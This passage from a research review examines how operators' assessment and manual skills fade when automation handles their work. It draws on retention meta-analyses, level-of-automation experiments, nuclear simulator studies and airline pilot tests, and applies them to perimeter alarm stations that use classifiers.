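which comes to about 28 percent after a year. If the loss is instead a constant amount each month, starting from the full gain, everything has gone after 13 months and about 8 percent is left after 12. Both shapes are assumptions.

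The line in Tatel's dissertation is also straight but doesn't start from the full gain. It includes a drop of 0.25 standard deviations that is already there at the shortest intervals. With an average gain from training of 1.49 standard deviations, and a monthly loss of about 0.078 before rounding, the line is

share left = 1 − (0.25 + 0.078t) / 1.49

This leaves about 20 percent after a year.

| Months without practice | Exponential | Straight line from the full gain | Tatel's fitted line |
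|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 77% | 68% |
| 6 | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| 12 | 28% | 8% | 20% |

The three versions hardly differ at six months because they all pass through roughly the same half-loss point. By one year they differ clearly, but perhaps not enough to matter much to a site. Suppose training raised an operator from 60 to 90 percent correct. After a year without practice, she would have lost most of that gain in all three versions, falling to about 68 percent on the exponential curve, 66 on Tatel's line and 62 on the other straight line.

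The fitted line doesn't show which shape is right. Tatel also tried curves, which fitted the accuracy results better than a straight line did. But those curves implied that people improve at some point as the break gets longer, which makes little sense, so Tatel kept the line. There is also little evidence at long intervals. Of the 493 retention intervals in the main dataset, 44 percent were shorter than a week and only 29 intervals were longer than six months. The data also have the same problem as Arthur and colleagues' table, because the long and short breaks come from different studies.

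### Fixed steps and continuous control

Researchers have long suspected that people retain some parts of a job better than others. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer studied instrument flying, in which a pilot flies by the gauges instead of looking outside. Their 1971 paper used a four-month break, which was long for research at the time. Arthur and colleagues cite a 1960 report by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer as part of the evidence that people retain continuous tasks, such as tracking a moving target, better than fixed sequences, such as the checks before a flight. One explanation is that people get more repetition while learning continuous tasks.

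Pooled studies don't consistently show that people retain continuous tasks better than fixed sequences. Arthur and colleagues expected that pattern but found the reverse, with a loss of −1.04 for continuous tasks and −0.71 for fixed sequences. They thought this was because 85 of their 120 results for continuous tasks involved cognitive tasks, which had larger losses anyway. Tatel found almost no difference between the two types of task in how fast accuracy fell, though continuous tasks did better on measures that combined speed and accuracy. Tatel concluded that the distinction may be less useful than researchers once thought, partly because real jobs contain both.

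Alarm assessment also includes both kinds of task. Acknowledging and classifying an alarm through the menus is a fixed sequence, while following a track across several zones is closer to a continuous task. If the older view is right, an operator taking over from a failed classifier might make mistakes in the menus before misreading the track. A checklist would help with the menus but do little for an operator who can no longer recognize the signs of wind at the north fence.

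### Visual judgement

The 2025 estimates come from skills with a motor component, such as surgery, resuscitation and sport. In the dissertation, Tatel excluded multiple-choice recognition tests, along with tasks such as visual search that earlier reviews had included. Tatel would probably also have excluded a test in which operators looked at video and chose "animal" or "intruder". The most precise estimates of skill loss therefore don't cover the kind of skill that matters most in an alarm station.

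Reading medical images is closer to assessing alarms. Yamada, Ehara and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of point of care ultrasound (POCUS) simulation course and skills retention*, followed 33 Japanese nurse practitioners and trainees who took a two-day course in bedside ultrasound. The researchers tested their interpretation with multiple-choice questions about ultrasound videos. The average score was 37.1 out of 100 before the course, 72.6 immediately afterwards and 71.8 four months later. The four-month test used new questions in the same format, so participants could not simply remember the answers.

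This is much less than the average loss in the motor-skill studies. Tatel's line for accuracy predicts a fall of about 0.56 standard deviations after four months, or about 6 points on this test, but the actual fall was 0.8 points. Scores for obtaining the images, which does involve hand movements, also fell only slightly, from 53.6 to 52.9 out of 71.

But the nurses had kept practising. The typical participant had done no ultrasound examinations in the three months before the course, and did between 10 and 29 in the three months after it, all under a physician's supervision. The nurses also kept a log of their examinations and knew they would be tested again. Yamada and colleagues had no comparison group that took the course and then stopped scanning, and they note that skills generally decline within a few months to a year when nothing is done to maintain them.

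The ultrasound study is better evidence about light practice than about disuse. The nurses each did 10 to 29 examinations in three months, roughly one or two a week, and their interpretation held steady. An operator who still assesses five alarms a shift gets far more cases than that, but may have no equivalent of the nurses' supervising physician and may never find out whether an alarm closed as a deer really was one. The nurses were also beginners who had just taken a course, and their real examinations may have taught them new things that made up for what they forgot.

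Airport X-ray screeners and sonar or radar operators do work even closer to alarm assessment, since they search displays for threats among many harmless signals. A retention test of these workers would be a better guide if it measured their ability to tell threats from harmless signals separately from their readiness to call something a threat, and if some of them had stopped doing the work.

### Experienced operators who still see some alarms

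Participants in retention studies have usually just learned a skill and then stop using it completely or almost completely. The published rates could therefore overestimate or underestimate how fast skill fades in an operator who has assessed alarms for ten years and now works with a classifier.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller loss among experienced operators. Practice beyond basic competence, called overlearning, seems to protect a skill. Tatel cites an earlier pooled analysis that found a moderate benefit. Arthur and colleagues found little effect in their own data, but 83 percent of their results had no information about overlearning. They also describe work by Bahrick in which people with previous training retained more than others who had finished a course with the same score. So if two operators perform equally well when a site installs its classifier, the more experienced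 one could be better a year later. Tests of working airline pilots, such as Casner's, are useful here because the participants are experienced people rather than new trainees.

It also isn't clear what losing half of the training gain would mean for such an operator. Tatel measured the gain from the start to the end of training, but a veteran learns most of what she knows about a site afterwards. She could lose as much skill as a trainee gains in a whole course and still be better than the trainee.

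The loss could also be larger than retention studies suggest, or at least of a kind they would miss. Psychologists have two main explanations for forgetting: memories weaken when people don't use them, and newer learning gets in the way of older learning, which is called interference. People in a retention study mostly go back to their ordinary lives during the break. An operator with a classifier spends the time learning another way to do the same job, reading a label and checking whether the video agrees with it. If interference matters, this new habit could make the old one harder to recover, even if she handles plenty of alarms.

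The classifier also determines which kinds of alarm she still sees. If it clears every alarm it identifies as rain, she gets no practice at judging rain alarms, however many others it passes on. For rain, she is in much the same position as someone in a retention study who has stopped practising completely, though she may still get regular practice with birds or stray cars. Her overall retest score could stay high while her judgement of rain fades, so the retest would need enough alarms from each cause to score each one separately.

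Finally, the site can change while an operator is out of practice. Typing was much the same task when Hill returned to it decades later, but a fence line can change within a year as trees grow, contractors move a gate and foxes dig a den by zone 12. An operator who assesses alarms every day picks up these changes as they happen, but one who doesn't can remember last year's site perfectly and still misjudge this year's alarms. A retest that used only last year's recordings would not detect the problem.

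## Laboratory and plant-simulator experiments on taking over from automation

Retention studies measure what people lose when they stop doing a task. Other experiments more closely resemble a classifier failure in an alarm station. In these, people work with software that does part of the job, then continue by hand when it stops. But the automated work lasts only minutes or hours, which is hardly long enough for a skill to fade. These experiments mostly show a loss of situation awareness.

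Mica Endsley is an engineer who has studied situation awareness since the 1980s. The slide presentation *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* (Endsley, 2000) attributed the loss of awareness in the out-of-the-loop problem to poor monitoring and too much trust in the machine, to changes in the feedback people get, and to a shift from active to passive processing of information.

### Slower decisions after an expert system failed

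Endsley and Kiris tested these ideas in an experiment published in 1995. People did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that uses stored expert knowledge to recommend decisions. They had varying amounts of control over the decisions. The system then failed, and they had to decide without it.

Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept, and Endsley and Kiris thought passive processing was the most likely reason. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, cite the experiment to explain why people who only accept or reject a machine's decisions often do badly when they have to take over.

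The explanation makes sense for alarm assessment, because an operator who only approves the label "wind" may not check the weather or the neighbouring zones, and so may know less about what has happened that night when the classifier stops labelling alarms.

However, people who had relied on the expert system also had to notice that it had failed and change how they worked, which takes time no matter how well they understand the situation. Slower decisions also aren't necessarily worse. An operator who takes an extra 20 seconds to assess an alarm correctly does much less harm than one who closes an alarm set off by an intruder.

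### Ten ways to divide a task

Designers can also split a task between the person and the computer. Kaber and Endsley divided control tasks into monitoring the situation, thinking up options, choosing one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation by who does each part, and the table shows six of them. The person monitors alone under manual control, the computer monitors alone under full automation, and they share the monitoring at the other four levels shown.

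| Level | Thinking up options | Choosing | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty university students tried the levels in a simple computer game. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the students earned points by eliminating them before they got there. The students had too many boxes to eliminate them all, so they needed a strategy.

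Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random, and the student had to work by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the game three times and asked what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made the decisions and the computer helped to carry them out. After a failure, they took longest to recover at levels 3 and 8, and also dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Both levels involved lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought students were so busy with upcoming boxes that they neglected what was happening then, including the failure.

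Endsley and Kaber (1999) gave a fuller account of the experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They concluded that people benefit most when a working computer carries out the task for them, but that if it fails, they have more trouble recovering because they had been removed from that part of the task.

The awareness results don't fully agree with those of the 1995 experiment. Students understood the priorities and progress of their tasks better at levels where they did not have to choose the strategy alone. Level 8 was one of these, but recovery was slowest at levels 3 and 8, so a person can understand a situation fairly well and still be slow to take over. Recovery also didn't steadily worsen with more automation, since it was faster at full automation than at either of those levels.

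Thirty students is a small sample for comparing ten levels of automation, and eliminating boxes doesn't require knowing how foxes or weather can cause alarms, as alarm assessment does. But the finding about queues may matter for alarm stations, where an operator working through a batch of alarms that software has put aside could be slow to notice that the software has stopped sorting new ones.

### Filtered alarms in a nuclear control room

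Experiments with professional operators in realistic simulators have found smaller effects. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) describes an experiment on nuclear plant alarms, which go off when a measurement such as temperature or pressure passes a set limit. A serious fault can set off more alarms than the operators can follow.

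Six crews took part, using a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator from the plant that the simulator was modelled on. Each crew completed 16 trials, an easy and a difficult one under each of eight alarm designs. Some designs showed every alarm. Others filtered out nuisance alarms, which cut the total by about half, or removed redundant alarms as well, which cut it by about three quarters. The filtered-out alarms went either to a list that operators could call up or to a separate screen for low-priority alarms.

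Every crew detected the faults and handled them effectively. Filtering had only modest effects on how well the crews ran the plant, their workload and their situation awareness. The researchers concluded that badly chosen scenarios or measures had not hidden larger differences. They thought the alarm systems were well designed and that crews made up for differences between them by looking for information elsewhere. But with only six crews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

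The operators had clearer preferences. They liked the strongest filtering best because it made important alarms easier to find and understand, and they did not identify any important information that it had removed. But they still wanted to be able to look up the filtered alarms when checking whether an alarm was genuine or working out what had happened.

This is good evidence that skilled people can work with far fewer alarms without an immediate drop in performance. It is less reassuring about classifiers that clear perimeter alarms. A control-room operator who doesn't see an alarm about water pressure can still read the pressure on another display, but if a classifier wrongly clears an alarm caused by an intruder, there may be no other sign of the intruder. The crews also knew the plant from their ordinary work, and the experiment did not test how they would cope without the filter after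 a year of using it.

### Automation in emergency procedures

The regulator later tested automation that carries out procedure steps. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes two simulator studies in which participants acted as reactor operators in three-person crews and followed emergency procedures. Under one arrangement, management by consent, the automation waits for the operator's approval before acting. Under the other, management by exception, it acts unless the operator intervenes.

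More automation did not reliably make the work easier. Management by exception sped up some responses, but in some scenarios people felt more rushed and reported a higher workload, especially on simpler tasks. They trusted the automation about equally under both arrangements. Their prior expectations of automation better predicted how they used it, and people who expected it to be perfect may have responded differently from the rest.

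A similar choice arises at an alarm station. A classifier that suggests "animal" and waits for the operator to close the alarm works by consent, while one that closes it after ten seconds unless she objects works by exception. A countdown on every alarm could tire her, even though the second arrangement might seem to demand less. The studies don't show which arrangement would leave her better at assessing alarms alone, because they report effects on people using the automation, not on people who have lost it after months of use.

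### The dispute over levels of automation

Many researchers predict that higher levels of automation improve routine work and reduce workload, but leave people less aware and less able to cope when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review article, argues that the more reliable a system becomes, the less aware its operators are and the less likely they are to take over successfully.

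Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that these predictions hold for professionals doing complex work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they list simulator studies going back to 1997, most of them at Halden, on subjects such as trust, automated procedures and teamwork. They say the standard models were little use for predicting how operators would perform in those studies.

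Jamieson and Skraaning set out their full case in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a reply to David Kaber, Endsley's partner in the box experiment. The main support for the lumberjack effect was a 2014 analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 used anyone other than students. One of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise.

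Jamieson and Skraaning added the results of their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators to the results of these four. The table shows the rank correlation between each outcome and the amount of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the outcome always rose as automation increased, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship. A dash means the experiment has no result for that outcome.

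| Participants | Routine performance on the main task | Main task after returning to manual work | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their expertise | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Military personnel on a futuristic task | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – |
| Nuclear plant operators | 0 | – | 1 |

The results show little pattern, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts mostly positive results in the first column and mostly negative ones in the other two. The plant operators, who worked with four levels of automated procedures, became more aware as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the models may work for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but think it unsafe to apply them to nuclear plants.

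They also question whether the models could ever be accurate enough to guide designers, since that would take far more data on human performance than anyone is likely to collect. Some practitioners have found the levels unhelpful too. Several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and then dropped them, because pilots switch autopilot features on and off in combinations that can't be ranked in a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

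Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber agrees individual experiments have produced inconsistent results. He would still keep the levels because they are handy and researchers have nothing better to offer designers, but he wants more detailed models. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly isn't handy, and that designers can give it up before there is a replacement. Given 65 years of research, they suspect the concept itself is at fault.

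In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning reported a direct test of the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. They did not find the effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who support the effect, argued in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that weaknesses in the simulation, the measures and the results made this conclusion much less secure.

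The critics' objection also holds for the earlier table. Only one of its five experiments, with air traffic controllers, has any result for the return to manual work, which is the part of the prediction that matters most when a classifier fails. The table shows that professionals using automation don't always lose awareness, but it provides almost no evidence on how well they take over. Experiments with professionals also tend to be small, so failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there isn't one.

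Other research outside the usual laboratory tasks has favoured automation. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that more automation in a complex control environment reduced people's workload, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. But the disruptions affected the work rather than the automation, and the automation may have helped people through them.

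Neither the student experiments nor the plant-simulator experiments are clearly the better guide to an alarm station. Alarm operators are professionals with years of experience, like the plant crews. But their task resembles the students' game in some ways, because they judge a stream of separate events on a screen, often quickly and with little other information. It is reasonable to expect some loss of awareness when a classifier handles most of the alarms, but not to estimate the size of that loss from the student experiments.

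### Hours of automation and months of automation

Neither side's experiments can show a skill fading over months. In the box game, a student had at most seven minutes of automated work in a trial before any takeover. Even a whole shift is very short compared with the intervals in the retention studies. At Tatel's average rate of decline, accuracy would fall by about a thousandth of a standard deviation after eight hours without practice.

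The participants' skills were also fresh, because the students had just learned the game and the professional crews did similar work for a living. If they struggled after a takeover, the more likely causes were losing track of the situation, noticing the failure late or having to change how they were working. They could recover from all of these once they were working by hand again.

For the same reason, a good result in a simulator doesn't mean the skill is safe. If Bainbridge was right about successors, operators who learn the job with a filter already in place might do worse than the Halden crews, even on the same screens. To find out, researchers would have to retest people after months away from manual work, as they have in refresher experiments in process control and in tests of airline pilots.

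### An alarm the classifier could not settle

After a complete failure of the classifier, the operator learns a little more about the night's activity from each alarm she assesses, so her awareness should improve as she works. When the classifier is working and passes her only the alarms it cannot settle, she goes back to watching after each one while the software handles the rest, and her picture of the site is out of date by the next. At five such alarms in an eight-hour shift, one reaches her about every hour and a half, and she may have to decide within a minute or two. She may therefore assess all five with poor awareness of the site, even if her skill is as good as ever.

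Experience doesn't remove this problem. Endsley described an airliner crash near Cali, Colombia, in which the crew was highly experienced. The pilots entered the wrong navigation point into the flight computer, and the aircraft turned off course. They took over a minute to notice and several more minutes to work out what had happened. They turned back towards the right course but kept descending, apparently unaware of how close the ground was.

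Alarm stations could make it easier for the operator to take over by showing her what the classifier has been doing. When the classifier passes on an alarm from zone 12, the screen could also show the nearby alarms it cleared in the past hour, the causes it assigned to them and how the wind has changed. The Halden crews wanted this kind of access to filtered alarms. But the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that looking things up takes effort just when the operator is busy, so the history should probably appear automatically.

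The alarm history helps only an operator who can interpret it. Suppose the screen shows six cleared alarms from the north fence, all labelled "wind", and a seventh that the classifier could not classify. An operator who assesses alarms regularly might notice that the first six came with gusts and the seventh during a lull. An operator who has lost the skill may conclude that the seventh was wind too. A better screen won't be enough for that operator, who needs practice assessing alarms.

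## Tests of airline pilots without their automation

Many airline pilots have flown highly automated aircraft for years, far longer than participants in most experiments use automation. A pilot in a simulator with the automation switched off is therefore in a similar position to a veteran alarm operator whose classifier has failed.

Pilots have to keep track of where they are and work out why an instrument looks wrong, which is a lot like working out what set off an alarm. They also have to steer the aircraft, which has no counterpart in an alarm station.

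### Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, including more than 600 in the past year. A second pilot carried out each participant's instructions but gave no advice.

To test hand-flying, the researchers had the pilots follow routes on autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer), and by hand using only the basic instruments. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or so far off course that the course needle reached the end of its scale.

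The pilots' hand-flying was largely intact. Using only the basic instruments as they neared the airport, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 chances, from altitude five times and from speed seven times. They did not do significantly worse than on autopilot, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying with only the basic instruments.

The pilots had more trouble when the aircraft was partly automated. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but 2 of 32 without them. Casner and colleagues suspected that some earlier speed and altitude errors happened because pilots did not fully understand how the automatic throttle behaves without the autopilot.

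The pilots did much worse at navigation. A computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg of the route, but in this test pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. They had all learned this in training, but none still practised it. Nearly all 16 could tune a beacon and fly to it. But four did not set the final course printed on their chart, seven misjudged when to break off the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the whole task without an error.

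The pilots evidently still knew how to use the equipment. They made their more serious errors when they no longer checked the chart, worked out where they were or decided what came next. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot has to build a mental picture of the flight and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work."

Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills survive long use of automation better than cognitive skills do, much as Mengelkoch's team had found after a four-month break from flying. However, 11 of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, while none practised navigating by beacon. Some of the difference may therefore come from how much practice each skill still gets, rather than how quickly each fades.

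### Three instrument failures

The test most similar to alarm assessment measured whether pilots could recognise a faulty instrument. A 747 normally monitors its own systems and warns the crew when something fails. The researchers secretly disabled these warnings and introduced three faults, one at a time. In the first two, the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator was wrong, but other cockpit instruments still gave correct readings. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

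| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed each problem. But only 69 percent checked the faulty altimeter against another instrument, and 81 percent worked out what was wrong with it. For the heading indicator, the figures were 63 and 56 percent.

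The researchers may have undercounted the pilots who checked the altimeter. They counted a check only if the pilot mentioned another instrument or turned towards the other side of the cockpit, so they could have missed a quick glance. Two more pilots identified the altimeter fault than were seen checking the altimeter.

Checking the altimeter did not always keep pilots at their altitude. Seven of the 11 who checked it strayed, as did all five who were not seen to check it.

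The airspeed fault was harder because all the instruments gave the same wrong reading. An operator faces the same problem when wind sets off two kinds of sensor at once. Fifteen pilots eventually identified the fault, but 15 also flew slowly enough to set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn that the aircraft is close to stalling. Half the pilots set it off no more than twice, and the other half between four and 13 times. A correct diagnosis can come too late to prevent the danger, as when an operator recognises an intruder only after several more alarms.

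These results may reflect automation bias rather than lost skill. Some pilots may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing serious was wrong. But pilots didn't always defer to the automation. In the altimeter test, 12 disregarded the flight director and followed the faulty instrument.

The pilots may also never have been very good at handling puzzling instrument readings. Three of the 16 did not report considerable training with them when they first learned to fly. Pilots who at least sometimes practised such problems in their airline's refresher training did no better than the others.

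### Wandering thoughts

Casner and colleagues thought pilots might keep their cognitive skills if they mentally followed what the automation was doing. They asked pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20 percent of the time on autopilot and 7 percent when flying by hand using the basic instruments. Casner told Inside Science that pilots "get invited into the lull" when everything is going to plan.

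Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = .56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (r = .76). Casner and colleagues found no significant correlation between mind wandering and hand-flying errors.

This fits the idea that people keep a skill by following the automation's work. If so, an operator who watched a classifier assess alarms, and thought about whether it was right, might keep more skill than one who daydreamed until an alarm reached her. But the correlations are weak evidence. With only 16 pilots, the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about .1 to .8 for navigation and about .4 to .9 for the airspeed failure. The researchers reported a correlation for only one of the three failures.

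A more basic problem is that the researchers measured pilots' thoughts and errors on the same day. Pilots whose minds wandered in the simulator may have lost skill through years of daydreaming at work, or they may just have been less attentive that day.

### Recent practice and career experience

Retention studies do not settle whether years of experience would protect an operator's skill. Two research groups have compared pilots' recent practice with their total career experience.

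Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline. The pilots flew a simulated approach by hand with one engine shut down, then had to break off the landing because of cloud. An examiner rated 22 percent of them as only "tolerable", meaning they did not necessarily put the aircraft in danger but were no example to others. All of them had just passed their annual licence check.

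The pilots had flown an average of three approaches by hand in the previous month, ranging from none to ten. Those who had flown more of these approaches kept a steadier airspeed during the test. The correlation between the number of approaches and variation in airspeed was r = −.436 after controlling for total flying hours. Career hours in less automated aircraft did not significantly predict how accurately pilots held their speed, altitude or flight path.

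Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than career experience, but the statistics support this less strongly than they first appear to. The thesis lists 12 significant correlations for recent practice and six for career experience, most of them with measures of how pilots moved the controls. The reported p-values appear to come from a one-sided test for recent practice and a stricter, two-sided test for career experience. Under the two-sided test, only about five of the 12 would remain significant. Ebbatson also recorded 74 measures of performance, so chance alone could produce about four significant results for each kind of experience. The airspeed result is the strongest of the five, so it is better evidence than the number of significant results.

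In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline, comparing captains and first officers from its short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots fly many hours but land much less often than short-haul pilots.

| Group | Pilots | Average landings in past 30 days | Average total flying hours | Average years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
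| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 3,438 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 11,276 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 7,204 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 14,969 | 24.4 |

The pilots followed two radio beams towards the runway without an autopilot or flight director. One beam showed whether they were left or right of the correct path, and the other whether they were above or below it. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the path than short-haul pilots. A pilot's fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

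Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, reanalysed the same flights. The cockpit display marks deviation from each beam in units called dots. From their figures, the typical deviation between 1,000 and 270 feet works out at about 0.15 dots for short-haul pilots and 0.29 for long-haul pilots. The average long-haul pilot was about half as accurate as the average short-haul pilot, but still well within the licensing limit of one dot.

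In 2014, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues reported on 57 pilots, probably from the same group, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains exceeded the limit at some point, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 14 (Fisher's exact test), but the difference in average accuracy was much clearer.

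The long-haul captains had more than four times as many flying hours as the short-haul first officers, so long experience does not seem to keep hand-flying precise without regular practice. But the long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340, which is over four times as heavy as the A320 the short-haul pilots flew. Although the manufacturer designed the two to handle alike, the researchers accept that they are not identical to fly by hand. The difference in precision could therefore come from the aircraft, the amount of practice, or both. Ebbatson's comparison avoids this problem because all the pilots flew 737s.

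The 2018 analysis also found that short-haul pilots more often kept correcting their height, while long-haul pilots more often accepted a small, steady error. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar suggest that pilots with less practice may do this to save effort, though the A340's slower response could also explain it. An out-of-practice alarm operator might likewise settle for "probably wind" because a proper check has become hard work, even if she could still do one.

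### Does hand-flying fade?

Casner and colleagues found that pilots' hand-flying skills were largely intact, whereas Ebbatson's and Haslbeck's teams concluded that these skills decline without practice. The studies differ enough that both findings could be right.

Casner's study counted an error only when a pilot strayed by hundreds of feet or pushed a needle to the end of its scale, while Haslbeck's teams measured every small deviation from the beams. A pilot who drifted twice as far as a colleague but stayed within the licensing limit would have scored worse in Haslbeck's studies but made no error in Casner's.

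The tasks also differed in difficulty. Ebbatson's pilots had to handle a failed engine and a shifting crosswind, which could expose a weakness that ordinary flying would not.

Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots who averaged about 16 landings a month with pilots who averaged two to four. Casner and colleagues had no group that often flew by hand, and most of their 16 pilots had kept up some hand-flying with the flight director on. They found no significant link between recent practice and performance during arrival or landing, but with so few pilots they could easily have missed one.

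The results suggest that experienced pilots lose precision before they start making dangerous mistakes. Casner and colleagues called the pilots' hand-flying rusty and recommended more practice. In similar tests, alarm station operators could still recognise a person climbing the fence in clear video while becoming worse at telling a crawling intruder from a fox in rain.

### Did automation cause the errors?

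None of these studies tested the same pilots before they moved to highly automated aircraft and again afterwards. Casner's pilots flew with and without automation on the same day, so the results don't show how well they would have flown without it years earlier. Ebbatson recommended following pilots as they moved from manual to automated aircraft, to see whether their skills changed.

The studies by Casner, Ebbatson and Haslbeck's teams also had no comparison group of airline pilots who still flew without automation. A study Veillette reported in 1995 came closer to having one. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, it found that pilots used to automation strayed further from the ideal flight path than other airline pilots. This supports the idea that automation causes the loss of skill, although pilots who fly different aircraft may also differ in age, training or routes.

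Pilots have some choice about when to turn off the autopilot, so even the link between recent practice and skill could arise because those who are good at hand-flying do it more often. Ebbatson noted that a pilot's attitude to risk could also affect how much practice they get. Pilots' choices are less of a problem in Haslbeck and Hoermann's comparison, because the number of landings depends mostly on whether a pilot flies short or long routes.

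The choice of participants may have hidden some of the loss. Pilots volunteered for the Casner and Ebbatson studies, and those who doubted their skills may have stayed away. Ebbatson's pilots had also just finished a licence check, so they came to the test with some recent practice. Haslbeck's teams largely avoided self-selection because the airline scheduled pilots for the test as part of their normal work.

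Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, says that Casner and colleagues found a decline of about 30 percent in cognitive flying skills after four months without practice. Their paper contains no such result, and they could not have measured a decline because they tested each pilot only once. Leonidov used the figure to help estimate how often pilots should practise. If skill declined exponentially by 30 percent every four months, it would fall below Leonidov's minimum of 80 percent after about two and a half months. Casner's study gives a site no basis for adopting that interval.

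Leonidov also examined reports of 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which crews lost control of an airliner. In 41 of them, investigators cited poor manual flying, slow recognition of what the aircraft was doing or wrong control inputs. So such skills still matter in an emergency, but accident reports rarely show whether a pilot had lost a skill or never had it.

### From cockpit to alarm station

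For alarm assessment, the failure test suggests that people may still notice that something is odd even after they have become worse at checking it and working out the cause. Casner's study shows that experienced people can be good at noticing a problem but bad at checking and diagnosing it, though it can't establish that the pilots' skills had declined.

Suppose the classifier labels an alarm from the north fence "wind" on a still night. An out-of-practice operator may well sense that the label is wrong. She then has to check the wind speed, the neighbouring sensors and the video from before the alarm, and decide whether a fox or a person fits all three. If she skips these checks, her suspicion may be of little use.

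The comparison between pilots and alarm operators has limits. The pilots could see the faulty instruments throughout, but an operator can't notice anything odd about an alarm that the classifier clears before the operator sees it. An altimeter also has a correct reading, and a pilot can find an error within seconds by checking another instrument, whereas an operator may have to judge an alarm from only a blurred image and some knowledge of how foxes usually cross that fence.

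In Casner's heading test, 15 of the 16 pilots noticed a problem, but only nine identified the fault. A test of alarm operators should therefore record separately whether they noticed something odd, what they checked and what they thought the cause was.

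## Doctors' unaided detection after working with AI

None of the studies of pilots tested the same people before and after they started working with automation. Researchers have done this with endoscopists, the doctors who carry out colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects its lining on a screen, mainly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

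AI systems analyse the same video and mark suspected adenomas as they appear. The system tested in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, for example, draws a blue square around each one. The doctor still sees the whole image and decides what the marked spot is, so this software works like an alarm classifier that only advises.

The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

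### The fall at four Polish centres

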